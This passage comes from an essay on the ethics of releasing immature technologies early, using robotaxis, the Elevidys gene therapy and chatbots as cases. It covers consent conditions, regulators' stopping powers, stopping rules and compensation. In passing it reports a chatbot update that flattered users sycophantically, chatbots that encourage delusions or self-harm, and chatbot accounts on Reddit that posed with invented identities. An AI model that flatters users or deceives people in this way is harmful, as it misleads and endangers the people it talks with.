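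Van de Poel objects that they don't say whether the group must be unanimous. Suppose 8% of people object to a plan, the highest share that could have objected in the sedative survey. Twelve people chosen at random would all approve it only about 37% of the time, so a veto would still block the plan most of the time. A majority of the twelve would approve it nearly every time, but the 8% would then have no say. Van de Poel doubts that a majority vote still counts as informed consent, although it may be justified as another way of respecting people's autonomy.

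The proposal is more useful if everyone in a group must be similarly exposed to the risk. In the earlier example, where driverless cars helped their riders but endangered people who only walked, a group of twelve would typically include one walker. The eleven riders can't consent on her behalf to a risk that benefits them and not her, so walkers would need their own group. If that group refused, its decision need not be final, but it would show which people the company still had to persuade, protect or pay.

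### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel therefore replaces consent with a broader set of conditions. He started from three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American rules known as the Common Rule) and sorted their requirements under four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted the requirements to technology:

| Principle | Conditions |
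|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring that also protects privacy<br>3. The ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate scaling up, to avoid large harms and learn more<br>6. Flexibility, without locking society in<br>7. No weakening of society's resilience |
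| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefits<br>9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. The people affected are informed<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve<br>12. The people affected can influence the experiment<br>13. They can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or particularly benefit<br>15. Hazards and benefits are fairly distributed<br>16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated |

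Conditions 10 and 11 split informed consent into two requirements, that each person be informed and that society as a whole approve. Collective approval could let a majority sacrifice a few people, so conditions 12 to 16 are meant to protect that minority.

Four of the conditions show most clearly how a robotaxi service, a drug with accelerated approval and a general chatbot differ:

| Condition | Robotaxis in a city | Drug with accelerated approval | General chatbot |
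|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Partly. Waymo publishes its crash rates, but Tesla redacts its crash descriptions. | Mostly. The American label must explain that the benefit is still uncertain. | Partly. Developers publish test results, but OpenAI did not warn users that its April 2025 update was sycophantic. |
| Can withdraw | Passengers can. Pedestrians cannot, short of avoiding the streets. | Yes, by stopping the drug, though harm already done may last. | Users can, but some become very attached. People whom a user harms cannot. |
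| Can influence it | A little. Residents can comment to state regulators. | A little. Patients can speak at public hearings, as they did about Makena in 2022. | Very little. The developer decides what to release. |
| Vulnerable people protected | Partly. Waymo changed its software for school buses, but some of its cars still passed stopped buses after the fix. | Partly. A doctor must prescribe it, but very ill patients may have no alternative. | Partly. ChatGPT has had parental controls since September 2025, but parents have to set them up. |

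Consent is strongest for the drug because each patient can refuse it without affecting anyone else, and patients get it through a doctor rather than directly from the manufacturer. Robotaxis are the hardest to opt out of, but the public knows more about the injuries they cause than about those caused by a chatbot, and a regulator can restrict them.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained on principles that about 1,000 Americans were asked to help write. The paper acknowledges that it did not address public input into other important parts of development. The participants could influence how the model answered questions, but they did not decide whether the public should be exposed to it.

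### Must every condition hold?

Van de Poel treats each of the sixteen conditions as a duty that other moral reasons can outweigh, and he accepts that experience may show that some need revision. He rejects reading them as a checklist. Read that way, they would have kept the ordinary car off the road, because pedestrians could not withdraw and cities were rebuilt around cars until many people had no other way to get to work.

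On this reading, the framework would not necessarily have blocked DDT either. It killed the lice and mosquitoes that spread typhus and malaria, which was a strong reason to use it at once against an epidemic, but a much weaker reason to spray crops everywhere before anyone had studied the long-term effects. The polio vaccine would have done well under the framework. Parents gave written permission for their children to join the 1954 field trial, and when faulty batches paralysed children the following year, the American government suspended vaccination and resumed it within weeks.

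This flexibility is also a weakness, because the framework doesn't weight the conditions. Two people could agree that a robotaxi service meets twelve of the sixteen and still disagree about whether to allow it. A company could also declare that the benefits outweigh whichever condition it has failed. How well the framework works therefore depends on the people who apply it, and van de Poel leaves open how the public debate should work.

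*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including van de Poel, 2025) gives a more definite answer for schools. Research ethics committees would check the conditions and could refer some later-stage experiments to a public committee. Researchers would begin with small controlled tests and expand in steps. Dekker and colleagues recommend this sequence for tools that leave the teacher in charge and would require it when the software takes over supervision from the teacher. No such committee reviews most chatbot releases, so developers assess their own experiments.

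Condition 8 is also weak. It requires only a reasonable expectation of benefits, not that they exceed the harms, because van de Poel thinks nobody can calculate the balance for a truly new technology. But a technology becomes less experimental as evidence accumulates. After 271 million miles, Waymo's injury record on surface streets can be compared with that of human drivers, so an expectation of some benefit should no longer be enough.

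### Are terms of service consent?

Companies that run online services usually answer questions about consent by pointing to the terms users accepted. This works for some risks. A passenger who orders a robotaxi can see that nobody is driving and can easily order another car. A user who has read that a chatbot's answers may be wrong has similarly accepted that risk, at least for questions whose answers she can check.

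Consent through a privacy policy works much less well for experiments. In 2014 Facebook's researchers reported that they had altered what nearly 700,000 users saw to study their emotions, and the company cited its data policy as the basis for consent. *Informed Consent for Human Testing* (2016), a law review note, argues that such consent does not adequately protect users and that social media research needs structured standards of its own.

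More recently, researchers secretly posted comments written by chatbots on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the comments, members complained that they had not consented and that the chatbots had invented identities, including professional and trauma-related ones. The forum's rules also prohibited undisclosed automation. Although members had accepted Reddit's terms, they had not agreed to confide in a machine posing as a trauma victim. *How Far Did They Go?* suggests that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community, because such an experiment can damage a forum as well as harm its members.

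Accepting a chatbot's terms of service once can't cover everything that happens later. A person who signed up in 2024 agreed to use a product whose behaviour then changed repeatedly without her agreeing again. Her agreement also doesn't cover other people, such as a neighbour she might hurt because the chatbot encouraged a delusion. Terms of service are better evidence of consent when the risk is familiar, falls on the user and stays the same.

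### What children can agree to

OpenAI's terms require ChatGPT users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. The minimum age matches an American privacy law about collecting children's data and isn't based on any finding that 13-year-olds can judge how months of conversation with a chatbot might affect them.

To enroll a child in a study, medical researchers generally need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. American rules also limit the risk parents can accept for a child. If a study offers the child no direct benefit, its risk must normally be no more than slightly above minimal.

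A 14-year-old can reasonably agree to get help with algebra from a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes. She is poorly equipped to agree to the risk of becoming dependent on it, because dependence develops slowly and adults also have trouble noticing it. Her parents can judge that risk better only if the developer tells them the truth. If OpenAI misled parents about safety, as the states allege, their permission was not informed.

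At school, a pupil may not be free to refuse the tool, because it is part of the lesson. Dekker and colleagues warn that such tools can also reduce social interaction by making learning more individual, which could affect even pupils who opt out. Developers and schools therefore have to protect children mainly through how they design and test the product, with consent as an additional protection.

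### Can a state consent for a city?

In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because robotaxis had got in the way of fire crews, but California law gave the decision to the state. Two months later a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, which seemed to justify the city's caution. Waymo's later safety record supports the commission's decision.

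The commission was a lawful authority, so its approval arguably met condition 11, but that approval can't count as the city's consent. San Francisco has about 2% of California's population, so a large majority of Californians could favour robotaxis even if every San Franciscan opposed them. The governor also appoints the commissioners, so their link to the people on those streets is rather distant.

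The usual objection to a veto is weaker for a city than for an individual, because a company can stay out of San Francisco and still run robotaxis in Los Angeles, but it can't run them in San Francisco while exempting one pedestrian. A city's refusal still binds residents who want the service, including blind people who can't drive, and it may also lead to injuries. If Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes held in San Francisco, there would be about 5.5 fewer of them for each million miles of human driving that robotaxis replaced.

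The case for letting a city refuse is therefore strongest at the start, when nobody knows whether the cars are safer and its residents would bear the risk of finding out. Once good evidence shows fewer injuries, the state has a better reason to overrule the city. Even then, local officials know things that a state regulator may not, such as which streets fire engines use. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can order robotaxis to leave or avoid an area, which gives them some control without a veto over the whole service.

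## Limits, stopping rules and compensation

Many early releases are defensible only with limits. In California, for example, an emergency official can order robotaxis out of a street while the rest of the service keeps running. It may be right to release an immature system in a few places but not everywhere, and only while someone monitors it, someone can stop it, and the people it injures receive compensation. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators of new technologies normally revise their rules as evidence comes in, because they know so little at the start.

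### How California limits robotaxis

California makes companies expand in steps. Before offering a commercial driverless service, they must test with a driver in the car and then without one, covering at least 100,000 miles in total for ordinary cars, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. That distance can expose gross faults, but it shows very little about how often the cars injure people. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with that rate would have a 69% chance of covering 100,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car with three times that rate would have a 32% chance.

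The state therefore depends heavily on monitoring after release. Under the California DMV's 2026 rules, companies must report crashes and, every quarter, how far each car drove itself, when cars got stuck and when the driving system failed. Since July, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice. The company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The department can also demand information after a credible report from the public. Some of these reports can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt, as happened on the freeways.

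Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes failures the following spring. On April 11, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and this happened five more times on April 19. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

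Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 cars in June. This was the fleet's sixth recall, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, after others over problems such as flooded roads and school buses. By June 29, every car had software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. According to the recall report, freeway operations began to resume on June 25. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) dates the return of public service to the end of July, starting in Phoenix, so the June 25 date may refer to driving without passengers.

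On November 5, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and Potter describes an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. The department's order took effect on November 11, but the public didn't learn of it until November 17 (Paoletto, 2026, in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a department spokesperson, who said that the cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents.

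Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also stopped freeway rides in every other state, though Sataua reports that it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On November 20, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) still reported the nationwide pause as the latest news.

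The rules allow the department to act at once against an "imminent hazard". It can restrict the number of cars, the area, the types of road or the hours, or require a person in the car. The company can ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem.

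### May a regulator stop a service that is safer overall?

Waymo's supporters can argue that the order will cause injuries, because passengers who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may go in an ordinary car instead. Suppose that human drivers take over a million freeway miles a week and have one injury crash per million miles. Suppose also that Waymo's cars, apart from their trouble with construction zones, would have had half as many. The order would then lead to 26 more injury crashes a year. Waymo's cars had entered closed zones on at least four days since April without hurting anyone.

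The department can reply that these crashes would mostly be minor, whereas a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people on foot. If one death counts as much as 100 minor injuries, the order must prevent about one death every four years to be worthwhile. Nobody knows whether it will, but the cars repeated the fault after a recall meant to fix it, which is a good reason to distrust the next assurance that it is fixed.

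Waymo's overall record, which leaves out freeways, doesn't settle whether to stop part of its service. Aviation regulators routinely stop one part of a very safe service. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. Nobody died, and flying remained far safer than driving, but the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 planes of the same model for about three weeks. Some passengers may have driven instead. If regulators had to wait for deaths before acting, they would have to demand much more evidence before approving anything.

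A regulator may therefore stop part of a service that is safer overall than human drivers, if the danger is specific and the order is no wider than necessary. The California order mostly meets this standard, because it did not restrict surface streets and Waymo can still test on freeways elsewhere. It is less clear whether a narrower order would have worked. If most closures happen at night, banning freeway trips only at night might have removed much of the danger without affecting daytime passengers.

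The order's main weakness is that the department has set no date and no pass mark. It wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it hasn't said how reliably. By the 3 / F rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake to show that its cars enter fewer than one closed zone in 1,000. It could collect that evidence with specialists on board, as long as it counted every time they had to take over. Without a pass mark, Waymo can't tell when it has done enough, and the department could keep the cars off the freeways long after the danger had gone.

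### Elevidys

Road workers got nothing in return for the danger from Waymo's cars. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, raised a different problem because the patients it might kill were also the ones requesting it. Duchenne is an inherited disease that destroys the muscles. Most patients are boys, who typically lose the ability to walk by their early teens and die in their twenties or thirties. The Food and Drug Administration gave Elevidys accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds in 2023. A year later the agency extended approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, although a trial of 125 boys had missed its main goal, an improvement in movement.

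In March and June 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, announced that two teenagers had died of liver failure after treatment. Neither could walk. By that summer, around 900 patients had received the drug, roughly 140 of whom couldn't walk. Sarepta stopped shipments for patients who couldn't walk in June. In July the agency asked it to stop all shipments, after a man died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus to carry genes into the body. The company refused, then agreed three days later. Within about a week, the agency let it resume shipments for boys who could walk.

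In November 2025 the FDA limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk, added its most serious kind of warning and required a study of liver injury in about 200 patients. Sarepta planned a small trial to test whether an immune-suppressing drug would make the treatment safer for the others.

Two deaths among the 140 patients who could not walk is a rate of 1.4%, but with so few cases the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. Investigators attributed no deaths to the drug among the roughly 760 patients who could walk, so their risk is probably below 0.4%. If both groups had faced the same risk, the chance of both deaths occurring in the smaller group would have been only about 2%. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the dose depends on weight and older patients weigh more. The evidence was limited, but it supported treating the two groups differently.

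Many families wanted access to continue. Lost muscle doesn't come back, and patients who could no longer walk had the least time to wait for a better treatment. For someone with 15 years to live, a 1.4% risk of death shortens life by about two and a half months on average. A patient might reasonably accept that to keep the use of his hands for a few more years.

This is a strong argument for a drug that works, but no trial had shown that Elevidys works in patients who can't walk. It is also a single, irreversible infusion, and the antibodies it triggers may prevent a patient from receiving a better gene therapy later. If the agency had let these patients decide for themselves, they would have had a fair idea of the risk but almost no idea of the benefit. Continuing only within a trial was probably the best compromise, because some patients would get the drug and later ones would learn whether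 it helped.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Most of the decisions about Elevidys came after the deaths, while families, investors and politicians were watching. Large clinical trials avoid some of this pressure with a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for ending the trial. An independent committee reviews the results at planned times, while the doctors and patients usually don't know who is getting which treatment.

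In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting the drugs to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by comparing two of the drugs with a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial early, in 1989, because more patients were dying on the drugs than on the placebo. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

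Committees can't simply stop a trial the first time a result reaches the usual 5% level of significance. If two treatments are equally good, one look at the data has a 5% chance of suggesting a difference by luck. Each extra look gives luck another opportunity:

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The chance of a false alarm grows by less than 5 percentage points with each added look because each look includes the earlier data. Statisticians correct for this growth by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under the common O'Brien–Fleming rule, a trial with five looks stops at the second only if a difference at least that large would arise by luck about once in 770 trials. By the fifth look, the threshold is about once in 24. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

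Committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than for stopping it because of benefit. Stopping over a false alarm may deprive future patients of a useful drug, but missing a real harm leaves volunteers exposed to it. Stopping early also makes the result less accurate, because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the difference.

### A stopping rule for a fleet or a chatbot

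A robotaxi company looks at its data every day, so it needs a rule that remains valid however often anyone looks. One method gives the fleet a score that starts at 1 and compares two explanations of the record: that the injury crash rate is still the usual 0.67 per million miles, or that it has doubled. After k injury crashes in M million miles, the score is

2^k × e^(−0.67M).

Each crash doubles the score, and each million miles roughly halves it. Suppose the company must pause the service if the score goes above 20. If the crash rate hasn't changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most one in 20, even if somebody checks every hour. If the crash rate has doubled, the score will typically pass 20 after about 13 million miles, or a little over three weeks of Waymo's recent driving.

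The score has to restart with each major software update. Otherwise, after a year of normal driving, it would be so low that a dangerous update would take about ten months to push it above 20. But each restart creates a new chance of a false alarm, so a company that releases 20 major updates a year should expect up to one false alarm a year. A first alarm might therefore require an urgent review or a return to the previous version instead of a complete stop.

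This rule would have missed the freeway fault, which caused no reported injuries, so a fleet also needs separate limits on particular dangerous acts. A limit on entering closures should count the closures entered rather than the cars that entered them, because all the cars run the same software and the seven cars in May may have all made the same mistake.

A chatbot needs a different kind of count because its developer rarely learns what happens to users. The developer could have trained reviewers read a random sample of high-risk conversations, with names removed, and count replies that encourage self-harm or support a delusion. If the old version gives such replies in 2% of these conversations and the new one in 4%, about 1,140 conversations from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A workable pair of rules might look like this:

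| Fixed in advance | Robotaxi fleet | Chatbot update |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Injury crashes, and closed zones entered | Dangerous replies in sampled conversations |
| Comparison | The rate under earlier software | The previous version, which some users keep |
| Trigger | A score above 20, or two closures entered in 90 days | Clear evidence that the rate has risen |
| What stops | The new software, or freeway trips only | The update, with users returned to the old version |
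| Who decides | The state regulator | A committee that the developer doesn't control |
| How it resumes | 3,000 closures with no mistake | A new version passes the same test |

Setting the numbers before release, when nobody yet knows whom they will inconvenience, matters more than their exact values. Independent oversight may be the hardest part to arrange for a chatbot, since American law doesn't require a developer to give an outside committee the power to stop a deployment.

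Stopping can also hurt people who rely on the product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A stopping rule for chatbots therefore needs a plan for withdrawing the product, such as giving users advance notice, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

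*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models how much evidence a regulator should demand before a product's release if it can stop the product afterwards. The model has two phases. Before release, someone pays for research and becomes more or less confident that the product is good. The product is released if that confidence rises high enough and abandoned if it falls too low. After release, evidence keeps arriving, and the product is withdrawn if the evidence is bad enough.

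A simplified example shows how the two phases are connected. Suppose that a good product brings a net benefit of 1 a year for ten years, and that a bad one causes a net loss of 3 a year until someone withdraws it. If p is the chance that the product is good and withdrawal takes y years, release is better than giving up when

10p > 3y(1 − p).

| Time needed to withdraw a bad product | Release is worthwhile if the chance that it is good is above |
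|---|---|
| 1 year | 23% |
| 4 years | 55% |
| 10 years | 75% |

A regulator that can withdraw a product within a year can approve some that a slower regulator should reject. These figures are minimums, because more research before release might be better still. But they show why an agency that took twelve years to remove Makena had reason to be strict at the start, and why giving it power to withdraw products faster strengthened the case for early approval.

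A company's gains and losses from releasing a product differ from society's. Suppose a product, good or bad, gives its users a benefit of 1 a year, a bad one also does 4 of harm to other people, and the company receives half of what users gain. A company that never pays for the harm will want to release the product whatever the evidence, and will never want to withdraw it. If it has to pay for all the harm, it will withdraw a bad product as soon as it recognises one. But because it then bears the whole loss and receives only part of the gain, it will also refuse to release anything with less than a 41% chance of being good, even though society would benefit from release at 23%.

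Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani conclude that lawmakers should not impose liability for products with large benefits to others, such as innovative drugs, because it would discourage companies from developing them. Where those benefits are small, they consider liability useful for preventing too much experimentation. They also advise lawmakers who require approval to make it lenient. They argue from incentives and do not settle who should pay the people who get hurt.

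### Unavoidable dangers and unknown defects

American law has long made an exception for useful products that nobody knows how to make safe. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law, calls them "unavoidably unsafe". Its main example is the old rabies vaccine, which sometimes caused serious harm but prevented a disease that was almost always fatal. The seller of such a product is not strictly liable, meaning liable even without carelessness, if the product was properly made and carried adequate warnings, and its benefit justified the known risk. The exception also covers new drugs when doctors have too little experience with them to be sure they are safe.

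This is close to a legal defence of early release, but courts have applied it mainly to drugs and medical devices. It fits robotaxis badly because a pedestrian never receives the warning, and a fault that a software update can remove is not obviously unavoidable. American courts are still deciding whether chatbot software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, go forward partly on the basis that its app was a product.

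European law also lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is a problem for anyone who justifies early release by what it will teach, because it may excuse a company from compensating the people whose injuries revealed faults that no test could find. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a company can't use it for a defect that an available test would have revealed. OpenAI, for example, would have struggled to argue that nobody could have found the sycophancy in its April 2025 update.

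The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It makes several changes that matter for immature systems:

- A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can be liable for defects that appear after the sale, including those caused by a failure to provide a necessary safety update.
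- The defence of unknown defects covers the whole period of the manufacturer's control, so a company can't rely on what people knew on the day of release if someone could have found the fault later.
- A court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.
- Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm.

Member states may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers the defence of unknown defects, but any new ones must be limited to specific categories of products, justified by the public interest and proportionate. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants still have to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody yet knows how courts will apply that test to a car that crashes less often than human drivers do. Such a car might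 well be defective if it drives into a work crew.

### Paying without proof of fault

Suing is slow and expensive, and an injured person may lose because nobody did anything wrong. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several American manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation programme that doesn't require proof of fault. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. A family applies to a special court, which presumes that the vaccine caused the injury if the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time. Otherwise the family has to prove the cause. The payment for a death is $250,000.

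In exchange, people lose much of their right to sue. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that they can't sue a manufacturer on the ground that it should have designed a vaccine differently. This is close to what Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani recommend for products with large benefits to others, except that injured people still receive something. The programme has paid about one claim for every million doses distributed. At 75 cents a dose, the charge raises about $750,000 for each paid claim, so a tiny charge on everyone who benefits can fund generous payments to the few who are injured.

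The value of such a promise depends on its terms. A separate American programme for COVID-19 vaccines requires strong evidence that the vaccine caused the injury, usually requires claims to be filed within a year of the injection, and pays nothing for pain. By 2025 it had paid only a few dozen of roughly 14,000 claims related to COVID-19. Some of the unpaid claims were surely mistaken, but few people would accept a risk based on that record.

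Robotaxis could have a similar fund. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, an average payment of $100,000 per crash would require a charge of about seven cents a mile, even if the fund paid regardless of who was at fault. A fund for chatbots would be much harder to run, because it would have to decide whether a suicide or a psychotic episode would have happened anyway. It might start with a short list of circumstances, such as a chatbot giving someone instructions for suicide, and presume only in those cases that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

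### Does compensation make a harm permissible?

Compensation alone can't justify a release. A man who breaks a stranger's arm and then pays for it has still wronged him. But someone who justifiably causes harm may still owe compensation. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. His need makes this permissible, but he owes the owner for the furniture, because otherwise the owner would bear the cost of the hiker's survival.

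Early release often resembles the hiker's case. Running a robotaxi service may be justified if it prevents more injuries than it causes, but that doesn't explain why an injured pedestrian should pay her own hospital bills so that others can travel more safely. She has a claim to compensation even if the company took every reasonable precaution and the regulator was right to approve the cars.

A binding promise to pay for harm, made before release, can help make the release fair as well as repair the harm. On Hansson's view, a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair exchange, and people who walk past robotaxis but never ride in them may gain little from the service. A guarantee of full compensation improves their side of the exchange, and could make an otherwise unfair release fair. The guarantee does much less for someone who is killed than for someone with a broken leg or a damaged car,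 because after a death the money goes to somebody else.

If a product's benefits exceed its harms, the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. A company that says it can't afford to pay may therefore be admitting that its product does more harm than good. But it may also be unable to pay because most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the company, as can happen with vaccines. In that case the public should help pay for the injuries, since it receives the benefit.
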